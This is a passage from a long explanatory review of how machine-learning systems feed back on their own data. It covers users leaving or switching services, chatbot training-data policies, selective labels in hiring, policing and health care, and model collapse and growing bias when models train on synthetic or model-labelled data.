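The right rule also depends on why people leave. Loan applicants may give up because a lender rejected them, whether or not the rejection was accurate. Equal approval rates would then retain both groups equally well, but equal error rates might not. Zhang and colleagues expect that people leave for a mixture of reasons and suggest measuring these before choosing a rule, though they had no such measurements. They also tested the rules on a standard set of income records, but had to simulate departures because the records don't include them.

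### When users can switch to another service

Both models assume a single service, so users can react to bad service only by leaving altogether. In a market with several services, switching can help small groups. If two services competed for the users at −1 and +1, one could give −1 and the other +1, and no user would have any error.

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this result. In its model, users gradually move to services that make fewer errors for them, and each service retrains on the users it has. In the stable outcomes, every group uses just one service, and adding services tends to improve predictions overall. But the model assumes that there are no more services than groups, so some groups may have to share. It also defines success by total error, which can be low even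 if a small group shares a service with a large one and gets poor predictions.

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who choose a familiar service out of habit with some fixed probability and otherwise choose the most accurate one. When habit decides at least half of the choices, a service can end up serving its own users perfectly and the rest of the population arbitrarily badly, even though a single model could have served everyone well. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialization trap. People don't use the service because it works badly for them, so the service can't learn about them.

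The proof shows only that such markets can exist. In tests on film ratings, census records and product reviews, standard retraining also left some services with poor accuracy across the whole population, although the researchers simulated the users' choices.

The two findings are compatible because Dean and colleagues measure the error people get from the services they use, while Narang and colleagues measure how well each service would work for everybody. The trap does little harm to people who are happy with a competitor, but it matters more for people who can't choose, such as employees whose company has picked one chatbot for everyone.

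### Do badly served users leave AI assistants?

AI assistants serve some users worse than others. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models gave substantially worse answers to the least fluent versions than to the most fluent ones. They didn't copy spelling mistakes, but their answers reflected the prompt's vocabulary and organisation.

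The evidence that people leave AI systems because the systems serve them badly is weak. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured the sentiment of software developers' prompts to an AI tool and checked who came back in a later period. Developers with more positive prompts were more likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. The study could not show that bad experiences caused people to leave, and it did not compare social groups.

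*RAW* (2026) presents a method for estimating the causal effect of a model's refusal to fulfil a request. It counts a user as disengaged if they send no further message in that conversation. Such a user may open a new chat a minute later, and the paper states that it does not measure account loss. The retention model requires that longer-term measure, broken down by group.

People can also stay and adapt. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), multilingual students in Curaçao and Aruba had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot that opened in English. They mostly used English, and two-thirds said they preferred it for AI. When the topic changed from university life to local food and traditions, the share of messages in Spanish or Papiamentu/o, the local creole, rose from 15% to 24%. The rise was statistically significant only in the sessions with a GPT model.

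The students may have used English because the chatbot did, so the result doesn't show that poor service in Papiamentu/o drove them away from the language. But it suggests a form of leaving that a developer would miss by tracking only how many people from Curaçao used the product. Speakers of a small language who use English with a chatbot remain in the developer's data, but their language largely disappears from it.

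A bad experience with an assistant in one language may also affect how people use it in another. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people wrote advertisements with AI assistance in English and Spanish, and they generalised from the assistant's performance in the language they used first to the other language. There was moderate evidence that people who used the English assistant first then used the Spanish one more. Bilingual users might therefore tolerate a weak assistant for longer after using a strong one, or avoid a strong assistant after using a weak one.

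None of these studies shows that members of a badly served group stop using AI assistants at a higher rate than other people. Differences in use between groups or countries can't show this either, because many non-users may never have started.

### Do developers train on the conversations that remain?

The other half of the loop, training on users' conversations, is better documented, at least as company policy. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations to improve it, unless they opt out. If users who have opted out click thumbs up or thumbs down, the whole conversation may still be used for training. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default.

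In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether their chats could be used to train its Claude models, as described in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). If users agree, the company keeps their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The policy does not cover commercial services. Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) that most major chatbots were still trained on consumers' conversations by default in September 2026.

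Under these policies, people can keep using a system and still be missing from its training data. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a chatbot's users, and half of its members opt out of training, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of every 100 users, the developer can train on the chats of 5 from the group and 72 others, so the group's share falls to 6.5% even though nobody has left. The policies don't show whether opt-out rates differ between groups. They may differ for under-18s, for example, since King and colleagues found that four of the six companies they studied appeared to train on children's chats and the others did not.

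Hashimoto and colleagues' model retrains only on data from current users, but a developer that keeps chats for five years can continue to train on those of people who have since left. This would slow the drift, as in the earlier filtering example where half of each round's text was fresh.

Chats are also only part of the training data, and King and colleagues note that chats alone are not enough to build a frontier model. Suppose chats supply 10% of the data, and the rest comes from a fixed collection in which a group has a 20% share. If the group's share of the chats falls from 20% to 5%, its share of all the data falls only to 18.5%.

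A large language model may also serve several groups with little conflict. The system in the −1 and +1 example has to give everyone the same number, but a chatbot can answer one person in Spanish and another in English, so ρ in the instability condition may be much smaller for a chatbot. The number of examples from a group may also matter more than the group's share of the data, as in Guo and colleagues' study of science answers. If that holds more widely, a steady flow of newcomers could protect a group even as its share falls.

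For these reasons, the runaway growth in the 2018 model is probably a poor forecast for the text that today's assistants learn from. The loop may be stronger where developers rely on users' reactions. People who have left a chatbot no longer click thumbs up or thumbs down, and they can't take part in the user trial for the next version. As the GPT-4o update showed, ratings and trial results can shape both training and the decision to release.

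## Hiring, policing and health systems that learn from their own past decisions

Some organisations' own decisions limit the data they collect, even when nobody chooses to leave. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and police discover crime mainly where they patrol. Such records have selective labels, meaning that past decisions affect which outcomes are recorded. If a program trained on these records also helps to make the next decisions, it partly determines its own future training data.

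### Outcomes that nobody records

The standard example comes from courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail risk scores try to predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will come to court, but if a judge detains the defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists published cases of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, credit, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

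The missing outcomes make underestimates much harder to correct than overestimates. Suppose a firm interviews applicants if its program gives them at least a 10% chance of being hired. The program puts graduates of one college at 20% when the true figure is 5%. The firm interviews them and rejects most of them, and the next version lowers its estimate. Now suppose the program puts them at 5% when the true figure is 20%. The firm interviews none of them, so the estimate stays at 5% however often the firm retrains the program. The bias in this example persists but doesn't grow.

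The usual fix is to find similar people who did get through and give their outcomes extra weight. That fails if nobody similar got through. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often can't deal with selective labels, even when the decision-makers used only information in the records. They suggest using experts' judgement to help fill in missing outcomes in cases where the experts consistently agree. The risk is that the experts agree because they share a prejudice.

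It is even harder if the decision-maker knew something missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court. For that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for how accurate and fair an algorithm could be.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Police records differ from hiring records in one important way. A firm that interviews nobody from a group gets no new data about it, whereas police who patrol one area heavily get a stream of new data that seems to justify the patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B:

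1. Fill the urn with red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes already on record.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to that area, and put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of crime. The model makes an assumption favorable to the police, that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go.

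If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn usually doesn't settle at the correct split of half red and half black. Its long-run share of red follows a Beta distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the final share of red lies between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. Early discoveries change the mix most, and later ones don't correct the imbalance because each area produces discoveries in proportion to its patrols.

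If crime rates are equal, an urn that starts at 60% red because of past over-policing will, on average, stay at 60%. The loop adds some random drift, but on average it preserves the bias without increasing it.

Unequal discovery rates do produce runaway growth in patrols to one area. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the urn model, an officer who discovers crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B will eventually go to B practically every day. They consider an allocation good if patrols match each area's share of crime, which would give B 52.4% of patrols.

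"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, B needs about 14,000 discovered crimes just to reach 60%, because the old balls dilute the new ones. The drift is much faster if the system discards old records. Suppose a large police force divides its patrols each month according to the previous month's discoveries alone. B's patrols produce 1.1 times as many discoveries each as A's, so:

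odds of B after *n* months = starting odds × 1.1ⁿ

This is the same arithmetic as for the quality filter that screened its own survivors.

| Month | B's share of patrols, uncorrected | B's share of patrols, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 87.1% | 52.4% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 52.4% |

The correction in the last column divides each discovery by the probability that police would patrol that area. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, and police make 90 visits to A and 10 to B. They discover nine crimes in A and one in B. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 gives ten each, which matches the equal crime rates. Survey statisticians have long used this method for samples in which some people are more likely to be included than others. Ensign and colleagues also equalize the counts, on average, by discarding 90% of the discoveries in A and 10%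 of those in B.

The correction needs at least some patrols everywhere. If police almost never visit an area, a single discovery there gets a very large weight, which makes the estimates unstable. If they never visit, there are no discoveries to weight. The method also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate once they arrive. If they search Black residents more readily than White ones, adjusting for patrols leaves that bias in the data.

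Residents also report crimes, and including their reports can bring the share of patrols much closer to the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues compared the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. By their estimate of true drug use, the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn used only officers' discoveries, the first area ended up with nearly all the patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives it about 60%. This reduces the error from 43 percentage points to about 3, provided that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate and patrols don't affect what they report.

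The researchers also simulated the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company that sold crime predictions to police forces. The algorithm resembles models of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. Over 300 simulated years, the share of patrols it sent to each area varied widely from run to run. With the correction, the shares stayed near the right split but remained noisy. Unlike the urn model, PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes.

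### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared the city's police records of drug crime with an independent estimate of drug use. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

Drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Ensign and colleagues' figures show the same mismatch on a smaller scale, with 609 recorded incidents in one area and 7 in another, although estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first.

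Lum and Isaac then gave the records to PredPol's algorithm and noted which places it would have targeted on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, even though the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The bias already in the records produces this disparity even without a feedback loop.

To study feedback, the simulation added 20% more discovered crime wherever the algorithm sent police, and included those crimes in the data for later predictions. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places then grew over the year. The extra 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop could work but not how strong it would be in Oakland, where police were not using the program.

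PredPol's defenders replied that it doesn't predict drug crime and that it uses crime reports instead of arrests. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives Lum's response. She says the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent check. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum points out that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live.

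That last answer is right, but the objection about reports is stronger than the FAQ suggests. Lum argues that reports may be biased too, since some communities call the police less than others. But even biased reports differ from records that the system's own patrols create. Giving reports half the weight in the urn model removes most of the runaway growth, though it would not remove a bias in who calls the police.

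According to The Markup (2021), independent reviews of predictive policing were rare because the companies had not released their raw data. The Markup obtained PredPol predictions, which had been secret for years, and found that they targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods more heavily. This is better evidence of unequal targeting than a simulation, but it doesn't show whether feedback caused or increased the inequality.

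### The Los Angeles field trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) studied a real deployment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a daily map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The map was randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The researchers later compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days.

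| Group | All arrests, analyst's map | All arrests, algorithm's map | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

These are totals for the three divisions, adjusted because one of them had fewer algorithm days. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes.

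The division-wide comparison is less reassuring than it looks because only about 6% of the arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes. Even a large change there would hardly affect the division-wide total. Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled with the algorithm, and arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's boxes containing about twice as many reported crimes as the analysts'. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third. This is a reasonable explanation for the overall increase inside the boxes, but with only 169 arrests in the analysts' boxes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate shift in the ethnic mix.

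The trial was also a poor test of feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which residents mostly make themselves, rather than the drug arrests that worried Lum and Isaac. The divisions also switched between maps from day to day. If patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, the distortion would probably have affected the analysts' maps too, and comparing the two kinds of day would not have revealed it. Finally, the study has no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

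The two studies are compatible. The Oakland study shows that drug records can misdirect patrols badly, and that adding the crimes patrols discover to those records could make this worse. The Los Angeles trial found no sign that an algorithm using reported property crime changed who got arrested, compared with a human analyst using the same department's information. The trial can't show that either map was fair. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a police force uses arrests or discretionary offences as input.

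### A firm that judges familiar groups better

Hiring can produce a runaway loop even if an employer has no prejudice and all groups are equally skilled. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, model a firm that judges applicants from a group more accurately the more people it has recently hired from that group. Each round works as follows:

1. Every applicant has a true skill, which averages 0 in each group, with a standard deviation of 1.
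2. The firm sees that skill plus random noise with variance σ².
3. Knowing that the score is noisy, the firm divides it by 1 + σ² and hires everyone whose adjusted score is above a cut-off τ (tau).
4. The noise for the group's next applicants is σ² = 1 / (*P* × *q*)^*b*, where *P* is the group's size, *q* is the fraction the firm has just hired, and *b* is a positive constant.

The third step puts unfamiliar groups at a disadvantage. Suppose the cut-off is an adjusted score of 1 and an applicant scores 2 on the test. If the noise variance is 0.2, the adjusted score is 1.67 and the applicant gets the job. If the noise variance is 2, the adjusted score is 0.67 and the applicant does not. The adjustment is sensible because a high score from an unreliable test is weak evidence, but it leaves very few people from the unfamiliar group with adjusted scores high enough to be hired.

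The fraction hired is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds τ × √(1 + σ²). With the values that Baek and Makhdoumi use for an illustration (*P* = 12, τ = 1, *b* = 1), two identical groups that start 0.4 percentage points apart end up in completely different places:

| Round | Hiring rate, group starting at 4.4% | Hiring rate, group starting at 4.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
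| 5 | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 12 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Long run | 6.7% | 0% |

Any group whose hiring rate starts above about 4.2% ends at 6.7%, and any group that starts below that ends at zero. If the firm could judge everyone perfectly, it would hire 15.9% of each group, so even the successful group gets less than half the jobs it would have without the noise.

The dividing line also determines which remedies last. If a programme raised the second group's rate to 4.1% for years, the rate would fall again as soon as the programme ended, but a single round above 4.2% would produce a lasting increase. Baek and Makhdoumi conclude that brief, drastic interventions work better than long, mild ones. They prove that hiring from a failing group at a successful group's rate for one round is always enough, if the failing group has a stable positive rate to reach.

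Small groups may have no stable hiring rate above zero. In the example, the hiring rate for a group of size 11 instead of 12 would drift to zero from any starting point. Small groups that do reach a stable rate settle at a lower one than large groups, because fewer hires make the firm's judgements noisier. If two groups compete for a fixed number of jobs and jobs are scarce enough, the smaller group's hiring rate can fall to zero even when both groups start with the same rate.

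The collapse to zero depends on the assumptions that only recent hires improve the firm's judgement and that the firm learns nothing about one group from another. These assumptions may not hold, and Baek and Makhdoumi relax both. Letting the influence of older hires fade gradually doesn't change the dividing line. Learning from other groups matters more, because it limits the noise. If that limit is low enough, the collapse never happens, and if it is higher, a neglected group ends up with a low hiring rate instead of none.

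They also simulated a firm that fits a standard regression to its latest hires. When the firm aimed to hire 30% of applicants, every run ended with it hiring either no one or between 20% and 25%, and a small initial data set made hiring no one more likely. One reason is that the regression pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, so a firm with little data underrates everyone. The paper shows that equal groups can end up being hired at different rates without prejudice, but it uses no records from a real employer and doesn't show that this explains any gap in today's workforce.

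Applicants may change their behaviour too. Microsoft Research describes a 2020 model in which people decide whether gaining a qualification is worth the effort. In its example, qualified students score above 1200 on an admissions test in one group and above 1500 in another. A university sets a single cut-off at 1400. This can exclude qualified students in the first group, so students in that group have less reason to study. Fewer of them qualify the next year, and the university raises the cut-off to 1500. Better data about applicants would not break this loop, because the cut-off affects how many students become qualified.

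### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

If a firm lacks data about some kinds of applicant, it can get more by interviewing a few more of them. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best on current evidence. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

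The researchers built two programs to choose interviewees. A standard one ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. An exploring one added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of 4 points. The standard program ranks the first higher. The exploring program adds a bonus for uncertainty, which brings their scores to 14.0 and 17.8, so it ranks the second higher because that applicant could turn out to be much better than expected. The bonus depends on how unusual an applicant's whole record is, including education, work history and demographics, and it shrinks as the program gets data on more people like that applicant.

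Both programs learned from applications made in 2016 and 2017. They then selected from 39,947 later ones, retraining after every 100.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard program | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

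Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants. The standard program cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring program more than doubled it. The researchers estimated that the people both programs chose were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The standard program did a little better on this measure, perhaps because exploration means taking some chances that don't work out.

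The hiring figures are estimates because the study's data also had selective labels. When a program picked someone the company had never interviewed, there was no outcome to measure. Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by reweighting those of similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates could be misleading if the applicants who weren't interviewed had weaknesses that recruiters noticed but the data don't show.

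The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. This made it possible to test whether recruiters had useful information that wasn't in the data. If they did, the applicants chosen by stricter recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they didn't. Recruiters also saw little more than the data contained, since they never met the applicants at this stage.

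Missing outcomes also affected the retraining. Each program could learn only from people whom both it and the recruiters had selected. If the exploring program chose 50 theatre graduates but the company had interviewed only five of them, the program learned from those five. In a live system it would have learned from all 50, and its uncertainty bonus for theatre graduates would have shrunk sooner. The 24.3% may therefore be higher than a live system would produce. It also covers the first 16 months, when bonuses are largest. The increase would last only if the newly interviewed applicants did well.

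The study measures success by the company's hiring decisions, so if managers undervalue some applicants after the interview, both programs will learn to do the same. Li and colleagues had job-performance data for only a few hires, which gave weak evidence that the programs' preferred candidates also did better at work.

The 4.2% figure shows that a program trained on past interviews can select far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than people do. Because it is an average over the whole test period, it doesn't show whether a feedback loop kept lowering their share as the program retrained. The exploring program's success supports the view that lack of data was part of the problem. A simple quota could also have raised their share of interviews, but in the researchers' comparison, the exploring program chose better candidates than a standard program with group quotas. In an extension in the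 2020 version, Li and colleagues found that exploration also helped the program detect simulated changes in applicants' quality over time.

Exploration is easier to justify in hiring than in policing. An extra interview takes some of the firm's staff time and gives the applicant an opportunity, while an extra patrol made only to collect data exposes residents to stops and searches they didn't ask for.

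### When cost stands in for health

A health system may record an outcome for every patient and still learn the wrong thing, because that outcome is a poor measure of the one that matters. Many American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more. It didn't use race as an input.

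Sicker people cost more to treat, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care is one likely reason, since people who can't easily see a doctor have smaller medical bills. The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy would have shown little wrong.

The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra-care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

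This is measurement bias, and collecting more records of the same kind would not have fixed it. The researchers worked with the program's manufacturer to change what it predicted. A version that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%, measured by the extra chronic conditions Black patients had at the same score. The test used existing records, so it shows how the ranking would change, not whether anyone became healthier. *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast interview with Obermeyer by the health policy organisation KFF, discusses how far the industry has come since. It remains unclear how many health systems have stopped using cost as a measure of need.

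The study measured bias at one point in time, not a feedback loop. Retraining could widen or narrow the gap between patients in the programme and those left out. If enrolled patients see more doctors, their bills rise, and an algorithm retrained on those bills may give patients like them even higher scores, leaving the others further behind. But these programmes aim to prevent expensive emergencies. If they succeed, enrolled patients' bills fall, and retraining would lower the scores of patients like them. Even without a feedback loop, the bias would persist for as long as Black patients had less access to care.

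Medical testing can create a feedback loop more directly, because a test result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Suppose doctors test one group less often, and a developer trains a program on their records, counting untested patients as healthy. The program will underestimate illness in that group. If doctors then use its scores to decide whom to test, they will test the group even less, and the next version will have fewer recorded cases to learn from. Hiring software can have the same problem. Li and colleagues report that developers commonly treat applicants who got no interview as people the firm would not have hired. They cite research that found such shortcuts tend to increase bias against racial minorities.

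## Models trained on the output of earlier models

Some developers train models on synthetic data, the output of earlier models, because it is cheap or protects patients' privacy. Others collect it by accident when they gather material from the web. For example, the image collection LAION-5B, used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contains pictures made by several older generators, as Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*.

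### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 5 of 1,000 radiology reports mention a rare finding. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new reports, and the next model learns only from those. The new set will have five mentions on average, but by chance it may have three or eight, and the next model learns whatever frequency that set contains. The count changes randomly from round to round, and if it reaches zero, no later model can learn to mention the finding.

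| Mentions in the original 1,000 reports | Chance of none left after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |

The risk depends on the number of examples more than on their share. A set of 10,000 reports with 50 mentions has the same 0.5% share as the second row, but the chance of losing the finding within ten rounds is below 0.1%. In a collection the size of the web, chance alone would remove only very rare things.

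Alemohammad and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that fits a bell curve to data, draws samples from the curve, fits a new curve to the samples, and so on. The centre of the curve wanders, and its spread gradually shrinks to zero, which is the core of model collapse. Larger samples slow both effects but don't prevent them.

Chance favours no group on average, but people's choices about which outputs to keep usually favour some groups over others. Many users publish only the best of several images, and many generators have a setting that makes outputs more typical and less varied. Alemohammad and colleagues represent both with a number λ (lambda), which multiplies the variance of the samples in each round. With a λ of 0.7 and large samples, the variance after five rounds is 0.7⁵, or 17% of the original. In the original population, 2.3% of people are at least two standard deviations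 above the average. After five rounds, the model produces a case that extreme about once in two million.

In the experiments with handwritten digits, models trained without selection produced illegible digits by the tenth round. Selection kept the digits realistic but removed almost all their variety, and the model produced nearly the same ten digits again and again. A developer who looked at a few samples from the tenth model would probably approve it. In the bell-curve example, λ is an evaluation criterion in the sense used earlier, and it keeps the output attractive while making the loop more dangerous for unusual cases.

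### When a model's labels become the truth

Models also add labels to real data, such as tags on photographs. If a later developer collects the tagged photographs, the earlier model's mistakes look the same as correct tags.

The main example in *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) is a set of photographs of women in hospital clothing. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label labels them all "nurse". If users then post as many machine-labeled photographs as there were originally, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. Doubling the collection again in the same way would raise it to 92%. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share at 67%.

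The second model, which guesses in proportion, is right only 56% of the time (4/9 + 1/9), whereas always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time. A developer who chooses models by accuracy will therefore choose the one that never answers "doctor".

Taori and Hashimoto work out when this kind of bias stays within limits. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*. The developer keeps all the old data and retrains. Let δ (delta) be the most by which the training method can make a model's bias differ from the bias in its training data. Then, in every round, on average:

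distance from the bias in human labels ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

The multiplier is 2 if people supply half of the new labels and 5 if they supply a fifth. If they stop labelling, there is no limit. The result also assumes that people's labelling habits stay the same and that δ doesn't grow with the data set.

The researchers tested this with two kinds of pictures. In the first test, half of the images showed dogs, and the first model's predictions matched that share closely. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the data set had grown.

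The second test used photographs of activities, some of which, such as cooking, were labeled female more often than male. In those activities, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Because δ was already about 20 points, the formula allows almost any result. After 16 rounds, the share of "female" predictions was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Activities with a male majority also became more male.

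Retraining increased the bias, but most of the distortion was already present in the first model. That model added 20 points to the share in the human labels, and 16 rounds of retraining added another five to seven. An audit of the first model would have caught most of the problem.

A third test, with a small language model, supports the claim that sampling is safer than always choosing the most likely output. When the model searched for the most probable continuation of a text, the number of quotation marks per output grew from 2.5 to 5.7 over the rounds. When it sampled, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The loop exaggerates whatever the model does differently from its data, which sometimes improves the output. With the search method, the output also became less toxic over time, because the first model was already less toxic than the training text.

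Preference training can make a chatbot give the majority's answer far more often than the majority's share justifies, as the earlier 80/20 example showed. Text from such a chatbot resembles the search method's output more than a fair sample. It may therefore be a riskier source of training data than text from a model with only pre-training, though Taori and Hashimoto did not test this.

### Chains of classifiers and image generators

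In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed groups through two kinds of longer chains. In a classifier chain, a fixed image generator makes the pictures, and each new classifier learns from labels that the previous classifier assigned. In a generator chain, each image generator learns from pictures made by the one before, while a chain of classifiers learns from the results.

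The researchers used four data sets. Two contained pictures of digits, handwritten or photographed on houses, which they coloured to create artificial groups. The other two contained pictures of faces. The chains ran for 40 rounds with digits but only 5 to 10 with faces, because repeatedly training face models took about a week. The table shows results for generator chains trained entirely on synthetic pictures.

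| Data set | Groups | When the pictures became useless for training | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Colour | Round 15 | Shapes like an 8, in both groups about equally |
| House numbers | Colour | Round 5 | Shapes like a 3, mostly from the larger group |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | Gender | Rounds 1 to 5 | The larger group, with the smaller one falling to 0% |
| Faces balanced by race (FairFace) | Race and age | Rounds 1 to 5 | No group, although the pictures deteriorated badly |

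The 0% for CelebA is the starkest result, but also one of the hardest to interpret. A classifier assigned a gender to each of 1,000 generated faces, and it may have been unreliable on such poor pictures. The task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, and the models were close to guessing from the start. By the time the smaller group had disappeared, the chain was producing nothing a developer would want to use. The experiment shows that a group can disappear completely, but not that this would happen while a system still worked well.

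It was also hard to predict which group would dominate, even knowing which was smaller at the start. With handwritten digits, the pictures drifted towards an 8, which looks like all the digits overlaid. The researchers had defined the class containing the 8 as the favourable outcome, so that class took over, but the balance between the colour groups hardly changed. In CelebA, the larger group took over, but its faces ended up in the unfavourable class, a pattern not found in the original data.

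The most practically important finding is that testing a classifier against its predecessor's labels can hide its decline. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier in the chains this way, accuracy was nearly 100% and the groups appeared to be treated almost equally. Measured against the original data, accuracy in the two chains that classified digits had fallen by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds, and the groups' results had diverged.

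A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose each classifier sorts pictures into two classes and disagrees with its predecessor on a random 1% of them. Every check between neighbours gives 99%. After 40 rounds, the last classifier agrees with the original labels only about 72% of the time:

agreement after *n* rounds = (1 + 0.98ⁿ) / 2

If a developer uses the current model to label the test for the next one, the test can miss drift that builds up over repeated training. A set of test examples labelled by humans before the repeated training began would reveal this drift, provided it includes enough people from each group.

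The design is close to a worst case because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding model. Collapse was much slower when half the training data was real. The researchers also simulated people leaving a system that served them badly. Balanced sampling repaired part of the damage in several chains.

### Does bias grow before quality falls?

A model's bias may grow while the model still seems to work well. This would be more worrying than a group disappearing only from models that were already useless, because developers would notice a useless model and stop. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report finding this growth in bias, which they call "fairness collapse".

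The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model first trained on 27,752 short human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. It then generated new biographies and trained on them, repeating this for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model was given the first 30 tokens of each biography and completed the rest, so nearly half of each text was still human-written. In the "few-shot" version, it was given three human-written biographies and generated a complete new one.

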